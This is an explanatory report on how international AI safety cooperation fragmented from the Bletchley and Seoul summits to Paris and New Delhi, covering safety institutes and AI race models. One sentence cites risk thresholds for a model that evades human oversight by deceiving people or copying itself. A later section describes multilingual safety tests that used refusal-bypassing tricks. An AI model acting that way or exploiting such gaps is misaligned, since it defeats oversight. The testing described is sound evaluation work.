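# Fragmentation of international AI cooperation as states compete to lead or to stay near the leader

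## What states agreed on AI safety in 2023 and 2024

Governments' efforts to agree on how to study, test and limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) took their present form at two summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. At Bletchley, governments from every inhabited continent, including China and the United States, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they could best address this risk together. Most of them have since put national strategies first.

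### Frontier models and why their risks cross borders

The summits dealt mainly with frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses a similar definition, covering general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Because the definition is relative, any rule for frontier models shifts to newer systems over time. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it three years later.

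*Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, argued that AI poses risks "in ways that do not respect national boundaries". A company trains a model in one country and sells access to it, or releases it for download, almost everywhere. Someone in a second country can use it for a cyberattack or to help make a biological weapon, and the victims may live in a third, whose regulators have no authority over the developer. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's expert High-level Advisory Body on AI, likewise said that national rules end at physical borders, while leading AI companies often have more influence over later uses of their models than most countries acting alone.

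If a few companies can prevent much of the harm at its source, the few governments that host them could protect a large part of the world by regulating well at home. An agreement among those governments would then matter more than a long list of signatures. But the panel also warned that competition may tempt governments and companies to cut corners.

The leader is the state whose developers have the most capable models, which in 2023 and 2024 was the United States. A fast follower is a state that aims to match the leader's models soon after they appear, at lower cost, instead of being first. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching it. Neither kind of state has much reason to accept a limit that its rival can evade in secret, which makes verification important. Verification is the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply.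 Fragmentation is the replacement of existing shared rules and bodies by separate national strategies and by groups whose members or rules conflict.

### Bletchley: a declaration, a testing plan and a report

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories' agenda was to work together to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own risk-based policies, including more transparency from developers, ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and tools for safety testing. They would collaborate on these policies "as appropriate" and expected their approaches to differ with national circumstances and law. The text has no deadline apart from an intention to meet again in 2024, and no body to which anyone must report, so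 it would be hard for one government to show that another had broken it.

A smaller group went further the next day. Ten countries and the EU, without China, met leaders of ten AI companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) and agreed on a plan for testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes this as an agreement to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. The wording that participants adopted, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations take place, under their own laws, and they "plan to" share results with countries where a model will be used, if they can do so safely. The United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute at the same time. Such institutes are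 state-backed bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

Participants also discussed stronger measures but put them off to later summits. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Another proposal would have presumed models dangerous, at least above certain levels of capability, and required developers to show they were safe before release. A third was for governments to test models early in training.

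Bletchley also led to a scientific report. Twenty-nine countries and the EU agreed to support it (Mexico is on this list though not on the declaration's), and the United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. Under the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a group of academics would write the report, a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise them, and British officials would provide the secretariat. The writers were to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, which made it easier for governments with opposed policies to support the same document. They released an interim version in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and presented the first full International AI Safety Report in Paris in February 2025. According to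 the UK government, neither governments nor industry influenced its content. Outsiders could check this promise more easily than any other made at Bletchley, because they could see whether the report had been published.

### Seoul: a network, thresholds and company pledges

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the three texts that governments produced at Seoul. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which supported creating safety institutes and interoperable national rules. In an annexed Statement of Intent, they declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety. They said they "may" take steps such as exchanging test methods and information about models.

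The Seoul Ministerial Statement had more signatories, 27 countries and the EU. It also added a plan to identify, with companies and researchers, the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation. Its examples were a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that can evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China, which had signed at Bletchley, is not on any of the three lists of signatories. Brazil and Ireland also signed at Bletchley but did not sign the Ministerial Statement.

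The most specific promises came from companies. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI of China, agreed to the voluntary pledges in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company pledged to assess its models' risks, set thresholds above which it considered a severe risk intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. It would publish all this as a safety framework before the French summit. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, including MiniMax and 01.AI of China, joined in February 2025, days before the deadline.

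The companies themselves set the limits they promised not to exceed, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They could withhold information from the public if it was too risky or commercially sensitive to disclose, provided they shared it with trusted parties, again as appropriate.

None of the texts from either summit was legally binding, and none contained a penalty.

| Commitment | Who made it | Who could check it | What could follow a breach |
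|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (Nov 2023) | 28 countries and the EU; later New Zealand | Nobody had the task | Diplomatic complaint |
| Bletchley testing plan (Nov 2023) | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Safety institutes, where developers gave them access | Bad publicity |
| Scientific report (Nov 2023) | 29 countries and the EU | Anyone, once it was due | Bad publicity |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent (May 2024) | 10 countries and the EU | Nobody had the task | Diplomatic complaint |
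| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Anyone, once the French summit came | Diplomatic complaint |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | The public, from what companies published; home governments, from what companies shared | Bad publicity |

### How the companies kept their promises

The promise to publish safety frameworks was voluntary, but it did change behaviour to some extent. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, just after the deadline, the list had entries for eleven of the twenty signatories, one of them a draft. By December 2025 it had twelve. The other eight included Mistral AI of France, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and all three Chinese signatories, whose absence *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness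 in China* (2025) also records. The failure to publish was therefore not limited to one side of the US–China rivalry.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was about 18 per cent. They acknowledged that a young field might naturally score low, but a company that copied the best existing practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Many commitments were also so vague that an outsider could not tell whether a company had kept them, which is a more serious problem for a system of pledges. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for hiring outside reviewers to check compliance. At the time, only Anthropic and the Emirati company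 G42 had promised to do so.

Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published no detailed information on its safety tests for over a month. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of violating its commitments. A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling them. The commitments do not settle the dispute, because signatories affirmed that they would report their models' capabilities publicly but not by when, and no institution had the authority to decide who was right.

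There is some evidence that peer organisation helps where law is missing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded 16 companies on a parallel set of American pledges. The six highest scorers, all at 66 per cent or more, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on compliance, though they may have been the companies most willing to comply anyway. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described fuller frameworks from five leading American developers, but said they still had "weak teeth". It also noted that the frameworks appeared as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU drew near. That timing suggests that law was at least part of the reason for them.

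### How many states took part

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also counted how many states belonged to seven of the main international efforts outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), the group drafting a Council of Europe convention on AI (2022–2024), a G7 ministers' statement (2023), the Bletchley Declaration, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Of the UN's 193 member states, seven were party to all of them, 21 to only one, and 118 to none. Those 118 included 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

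The figure of 118 is the more informative one. Only the G7's seven members could have reached the full score, because the sample includes a G7 statement, and all seven did. The panel also left out UN instruments, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, and did not count a state as a participant merely because it belonged to the EU or the African Union. Most of the missing states were not AI powers. Nine of the 118 are among the top 60 AI nations, according to draft slides on the same count posted by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The count is therefore strong evidence that most of the world had no say, but weaker evidence that the states able to build frontier models were absent, since China and the United States both signed at Bletchley.

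### Was there a cooperative order to lose?

By the end of 2024, governments that disagreed about much else had endorsed the same definition of frontier AI and the same account of how it might cause harm. The companies at Seoul adopted nearly the same definition. Bengio's interim report gave them a common summary of the evidence. The UN General Assembly adopted its first AI resolution by consensus in March 2024, although it addressed sustainable development rather than frontier risks.

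Shared testing was only partly in place, depended on developers' consent, and took place among the United States and its partners. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models for testing before release had not yet given the British institute that access. The British and American institutes tested a few models before release later in 2024, but no developer was required to submit a model, and no institute could stop a release.

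States agreed on no shared limits for frontier models, although ministers had planned to propose thresholds. Companies promised to set their own thresholds, which "should align with relevant international agreements", but no such agreements existed for frontier models, only older treaties such as the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Binding AI law was emerging elsewhere, but the EU's AI Act applied within one bloc, and the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, concerned human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) describes what states negotiated internationally as soft law, with only a few states taking part actively and continuously.

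Verification was even further off. People the UN panel consulted said that treaty obligations would have to come before any institution for monitoring and enforcement, and that nobody had yet made the case for such an institution. It is therefore an overstatement to say that a cooperative order later broke down. A defender of the summits could fairly reply that they were meant as a beginning. Some participants at Bletchley expected legal force to come later, and Bengio, welcoming the company pledges in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. On that view, states stood to lose mostly the next step toward binding rules after 2024, along with a testing arrangement that was barely a year old.

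## How the summits and safety institutes changed after 2024

Ministers at Seoul had hoped to bring proposals for risk thresholds to the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. None appeared there or at the following summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Meanwhile, the United Kingdom and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, as did the international network they both belong to. Many more states sign the summit declarations than in 2023, but they commit to less by signing.

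### How a summit text is made

No treaty governs the AI summits and no permanent secretariat runs them, so the host country chooses the name, guests and themes, usually with its own interests in mind. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Britain limited its 2023 summit to about 100 people from 30 countries. France wanted investment in its own AI sector and brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. The larger group made agreement much harder to reach, but the French government secured pledges of more than €109 billion. India opened its summit to 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a first-hand account that describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

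Before co-chairing the Paris summit, France and India convened a working group on AI governance with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group's two chairs, Singh and Verdier, describe seven months of meetings in which it looked for points of consensus and tried to map the fields in which AI needs governing.

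Diplomats and experts then negotiate the declaration, usually over several weeks. They bracket the passages they cannot agree on and, as the news site Worldcrunch explains, hope the leaders will settle them at the summit. Many governments have decided their position by then. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU member states had voted by the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, to let the European Commission endorse the statement on the Union's behalf. Only Italy added a reservation, because it wanted more details before deciding whether to join one of the initiatives in the text.

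Governments do not vote on summit declarations. A government that dislikes the wording can ask for changes or decline to sign, and declining carries no penalty. Few people notice when a small state declines, but a declaration about the most capable models loses much of its value without the United States, which leads in AI. The host therefore has good reason to listen to American objections in particular, and can either soften the text or publish it without the American signature.

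France published the Paris statement without the United States. Transformer's *Leaked* printed a draft dated 30 January 2025 and doubted that American officials would sign it, because of its emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. The final statement is almost identical and keeps the passages most likely to put off the Americans. Officials did change other wording in the last days. The 7 February version, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), said that participants had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, which was the working group's job. The final text, like the January draft, only takes note of discussions in other forums.

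### Paris: the United States and the United Kingdom stay out

The AI Action Summit (2025) lists 58 countries, including China and India, as signatories of its statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The statement's priorities are wider access to AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. Its new projects were a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on AI's effects on work.

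The summit statement still refers to AI safety, so CSIS slightly overstated the change when it wrote that the concept seemed to have disappeared from the official summit documents. The statement calls for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and notes the voluntary commitments that companies made at Seoul. But the only risk it names is to the integrity of information. It doesn't mention weapons, loss of human control or catastrophic harm. Transformer noted that it also omits the thresholds promised at Seoul and any plan for developing them. Anne Bouverot, the French envoy in charge of the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

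The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British government spokesperson who said that the United Kingdom agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because it found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder national security questions that AI raises. In July 2025 a government minister repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that AI legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security" (Twycross, 2025). Both pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

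Some observers suspected that Britain was following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to see exactly what the government disagreed with in the text. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that if the Americans declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States and said the decision was about Britain's national interest.

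The United States gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS reports that American officials objected to the statement's heavy emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best public evidence of the administration's views. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, said growth should come before safety, and criticized the EU's laws on online platforms and data protection for burdening American companies.

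Britain and the United States therefore had nearly opposite reasons for refusing. Britain objected that the text did too little on governance and security, while the United States reportedly objected that it contained too much multilateralism. Worldcrunch argued that Washington's problem was with a whole view of the world rather than the wording, in which case no redrafting would have helped. The next summit partly tested that argument.

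### New Delhi: nearly everyone signs

India's declaration was nearly finished before the summit began. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), sent to EU member states on 10 February 2026, differs from the final text mainly in small corrections. The remaining task was to collect signatures. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that publication slipped past the summit's last day, a Friday, while the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tried "to maximize the number". He had more than 70 signatories at that point and hoped to pass 80, and by Saturday he had 88. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91.

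The list published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) includes the United States, the United Kingdom and China, as well as Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, are not on it.

So many rivals could sign the declaration because it contains very little to disagree about. It omits the words "inclusive", "diversity" and "sustainable", which had reportedly bothered American officials in Paris, as well as "governance", "safety" and "risk". It uses "voluntary" ten times. The declaration takes note of a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI, and guides to retraining workers and running data centres. It comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley in a passage that calls a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" important and then mentions a shared library of testing tools and benchmarks. Global Government Forum's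 *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, in which companies made their own voluntary pledges at the summit.

| Text | Signatories | US | China | UK | Severe risks | New commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (Nov 2023) | 28 countries and the EU; later New Zealand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Study risks together; develop risk-based national policies |
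| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Gives examples, such as help with biological weapons and evading human oversight | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement (Feb 2025) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | None; mentions only risks to information integrity | Public-interest AI platform; observatories on energy and jobs |
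| New Delhi Declaration (Feb 2026) | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | None; takes note of voluntary projects |

The American signature suggests that wording did matter in Paris, contrary to Worldcrunch's view, but it is much weaker evidence of a change of policy. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the head of the American delegation, told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He welcomed the shift from safety to action to impact in the summits' names but wondered whether it was much more than cosmetic, since too many international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear". He offered American technology instead of shared rules, with public finance to help developing countries buy it. The United States and India also issued a joint declaration that week favouring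 an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

Brookings concludes, more hopefully, that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation even while it rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That could be right, but signing a declaration that imposes no obligations is compatible with almost any policy. A better test would be whether the United States accepts a voluntary step that requires it to give something up, such as sharing test results on an unreleased model.

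Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with the reasons it gave a year earlier for not signing the Paris statement. It said that statement was too vague on global governance and national security, but the New Delhi Declaration is vaguer, since it omits governance and has only two sentences on security. Britain may have decided that a text with such modest aims was not worth a quarrel with India. Still, it made the same choice as the United States in both years, and its stated reasons explain only the first decision.

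### The next summits

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing bodies such as those of the UN. Switzerland nevertheless offered in New Delhi to host the fifth summit, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028.

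The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announces the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to run the preparations. Half of the agenda is the economic promise of AI. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the other half is its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which brings back the word "safe" after the New Delhi text avoided it.

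NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Switzerland also wants to establish stable processes for international talks on AI governance. Earlier hosts did not stress this aim. Such processes would address a weakness of the series, since each host so far has started with its own themes and nobody has been responsible for checking what became of the last summit's promises. This is one reason the Seoul thresholds could lapse without any government having to explain why.

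### The separate summits on military AI

The Paris summit statement, like those of earlier summits, covers only civil uses of AI, according to a footnote in the version sent to EU governments. Military uses are the subject of a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in February 2023.

At the first summit, 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding call to action. About as many endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not sign. Kenya will host the fourth in April 2027.

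Support for the military texts fell by almost half in the same month that the New Delhi Declaration set a record. The United States declined to sign the military text and signed the New Delhi Declaration within about two weeks, so a general American dislike of multilateral documents cannot explain the difference. Rivals probably find military AI a harder subject even when nothing is binding, because a state that endorses a principle on weapons invites others to hold its armed forces to it. Once the two strongest military powers stay out, their allies and neighbours also have less reason to sign.

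### The safety institutes change their names and their tasks

The network of safety institutes that leaders had proposed at Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their resources were uneven. Canada gave its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, Singapore spends 10 million Singapore dollars a year, and Japan's institute had about 23 staff. The American institute began with a budget of 10 million US dollars, which observers thought small for the country with the most AI companies. Kenya, the only African member, joined before it had announced any details of an institute.

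Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Observers took the new name as a sign that the institute would not work on issues such as algorithmic bias or freedom of speech. These had never been the main concern at the Bletchley summit, so the change narrowed the institute's public remit but kept the subjects the government had created it to work on.

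The American institute changed more. The administration cancelled plans for its staff to attend the Paris summit, and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that this would no longer hold innovators back. CAISI would still evaluate commercial models for threats to national security, but it was also told to represent American interests abroad, including by guarding against what the Commerce Department considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI can still exchange test methods with other institutes, but this second task leaves it badly placed to help them turn test results into common rules.

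In October 2026 the administration renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for artificial intelligence since September 2026 and does not imply abilities beyond human level. That month the administration also planned to move three of the centre's officials to the White House.

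In December 2025 the network of safety institutes changed its name, as its two best-known members had already done. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK institute as coordinator. The new name describes a scientific group that shares good practice in measuring what models can do. It does not refer to the interoperable national rules that the Seoul Declaration had supported alongside the institutes.

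China, which had not signed at Seoul, is not a member. Around the time of the Paris summit it announced its own body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute, though CSIS notes that this body works somewhat differently from the British and American institutes. Members can still test many leading Chinese models without China's help, because those models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. China's absence matters more for models that Chinese companies have not yet released, and for agreement on methods. If Chinese and Western evaluators measure a dangerous capability differently, neither side has much reason to accept the other's finding that a model is safe.

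### What the institutes do together

The network's members cooperate through joint tests. In early 2025, members led by Singapore's institute tested whether a model's safeguards hold up equally well in different languages. Companies do much of their safety training in English, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English might comply in Malay or Telugu.

The testers evaluated two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were meant to elicit private information, help with violent or non-violent crime, or breaches of intellectual property, and others used known tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human speakers of the language also reviewed answers.

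The strength of the safeguards varied between languages and types of harm, as did the reliability of the AI judge when compared with human reviewers. The judge's uneven reliability matters beyond these tests because developers and institutes both use automated judges to score large numbers of answers. A country that relied on a test designed and graded in English could misjudge how a model would behave towards its citizens. The testers also concluded that literal translation was not enough, because a prompt may need different content to be a realistic threat in another culture.

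In July 2025 the network ran another exercise, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software and websites. It covered cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, and its main aim was to find out how such tests can go wrong. Agents are harder to evaluate than chatbots because the outcome depends on the tools and the number of attempts the tester allows, as well as on the model.

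These results are useful, and no single institute could easily have produced the first set, which required native speakers of ten languages. They are also quite different from what governments discussed at Bletchley. The models in the language test were already public, so the test could not have influenced a decision to release them.

### Whether safety work stopped or continued under other names

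People who attended the Paris summit disagreed about how it had treated safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that participants had to hastily organise presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. CSIS adds that many of the companies that had frameworks did not present them at the summit and launched products there instead. Critics thought governments had abandoned safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the event a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the summit's statement.

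In *Expert Comment*, however, the Oxford ethicists and legal scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcome the shift from rhetoric about existential threats towards the effects of AI that concern more people. But the summits did not simply replace one set of risks with another. RUSI found that discussion of current harms in Paris was "notably muted" too, and the New Delhi Declaration, unlike the Paris statement, does not mention human rights, gender equality or consumer protection.

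Brookings argues that the work continued. Bengio presented a second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, with practical material on testing models, setting capability thresholds and making "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a certain safeguard if its model reaches a certain ability. The OECD now runs a framework for companies to disclose how they follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct, and it is preparing a second version of the framework. France and India announced new institutes in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November, with almost 30 million Australian dollars over four years.

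Some of the evidence from Washington is weaker. Brookings cites April 2025 guidance for federal agencies to prefer AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", but the guidance covers the government's own use of AI and has little to do with what frontier models might enable others to do. Brookings also describes the American centre as still convening the network of institutes, although the British one had taken over that role three months earlier.

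Brookings is largely right about the technical work. There are more institutes than in 2024, they test more kinds of systems, and the scientific report has continued through two summits whose hosts had other priorities. The critics are right about what governments promise one another. A test can show that a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, but someone still has to decide how much help is too much and what to do about it. The Seoul thresholds were meant to settle this for all the signatories. Without them, each government or company decides for itself, and a developer that dislikes one country's decision can point to another's.

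The EU's AI Office is the only founding member of the network with the legal power to act on such findings. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, require changes where it finds a serious risk, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers come from the EU's AI Act rather than from any summit agreement.

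## Why states want to be first

When a government restricts risky AI systems on its own, any delay gives a rival time to catch up or pull ahead. Whether the delay is worth accepting depends on what the state would gain by being first and what it expects the rival to do. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when racing is in a state's own interest. Their models mostly concern a future system powerful enough to settle the contest, so they are less useful for understanding competition over today's AI systems.

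### Wealth, military power and prestige

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the closely connected economic and military arguments for leading, then disputes them. According to these arguments, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed the best humans at every kind of mental work, so it could automate most labour. Large numbers of AGI systems would speed up growth and invention, and the state that controlled them could turn its wealth and technology into military superiority. In the boldest version, that state would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all the others.

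A state might want advanced AI for the economic gains alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But a country that obtains the same systems a year later can still use them in its factories and hospitals. Wealth alone is therefore a weaker reason to race than fear of what a rival would do with its lead.

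Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop every incoming missile, so that nuclear weapons would no longer deter an attack. Supporters of racing add that an authoritarian state with such power might keep it permanently. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. In 2024 the commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

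There is less evidence about prestige. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that the winner of a technology race may gain prestige as well as power. The space race is the obvious example. The United States had given its satellite programme little urgency until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later, and from 1964 to 1966 it spent over 4 per cent of the federal budget on its space agency. Military fears also contributed to this response, since a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead. Still, prestige probably adds to the pressure to be first, because little of it goes to whoever comes second. None of the models below measures prestige separately, and at most it forms part of the value that a state places on winning.

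### Trading safety for speed

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, the disaster is equally bad for everyone.

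A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that gives up a little safety slightly improves its chance of winning, but makes a disaster slightly more likely if it wins. Each team cuts its precautions until these effects balance, given what the others are doing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Teams cut less when their capabilities vary widely, because skill then mostly decides the race and cutting safety gains little. If capabilities hardly vary, the teams take almost no precautions.

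The risks teams take also depend on what they know about each other. Teams that know only their own capability take more risks the weaker they are. If all teams know each other's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the winner has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

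For an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams or giving them more information usually raises the risk of disaster, but there are exceptions. More information lowers the risk for two teams when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only up to 1, so that cutting safety greatly improves a team's chance of winning. The risk is then 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, but 42 per cent if each also knows the other's. Extra teams can lower the risk when capabilities vary widely and teams know only their own, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks. With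 enmity of 0.5 and capabilities up to 5, moving from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

These percentages are not estimates of the danger of real AI development, because nobody has measured enmity between governments on the model's scale, or how much speed a developer gains by giving up a given amount of safety. The model is more useful for identifying what raises or lowers the risk, but its conclusion about information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins.

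### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption by adding luck. In their model, a higher score only improves a state's chance of winning, and the size of the improvement depends on a quantity they call decisiveness. At zero decisiveness, chance alone decides the winner. At very high values, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues' model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from each bit of safety it gives up.

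In the newer model, when capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. With enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. The harmful effect of information in the older model is therefore a special case, though it may be an important one if the last stage of an AI race is highly decisive.

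Governments have difficulty telling which kind of race they are in. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify and suggest judging it by how certain scientists are about the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how much longer the bomb would take, and the government greatly increased its spending on the project.

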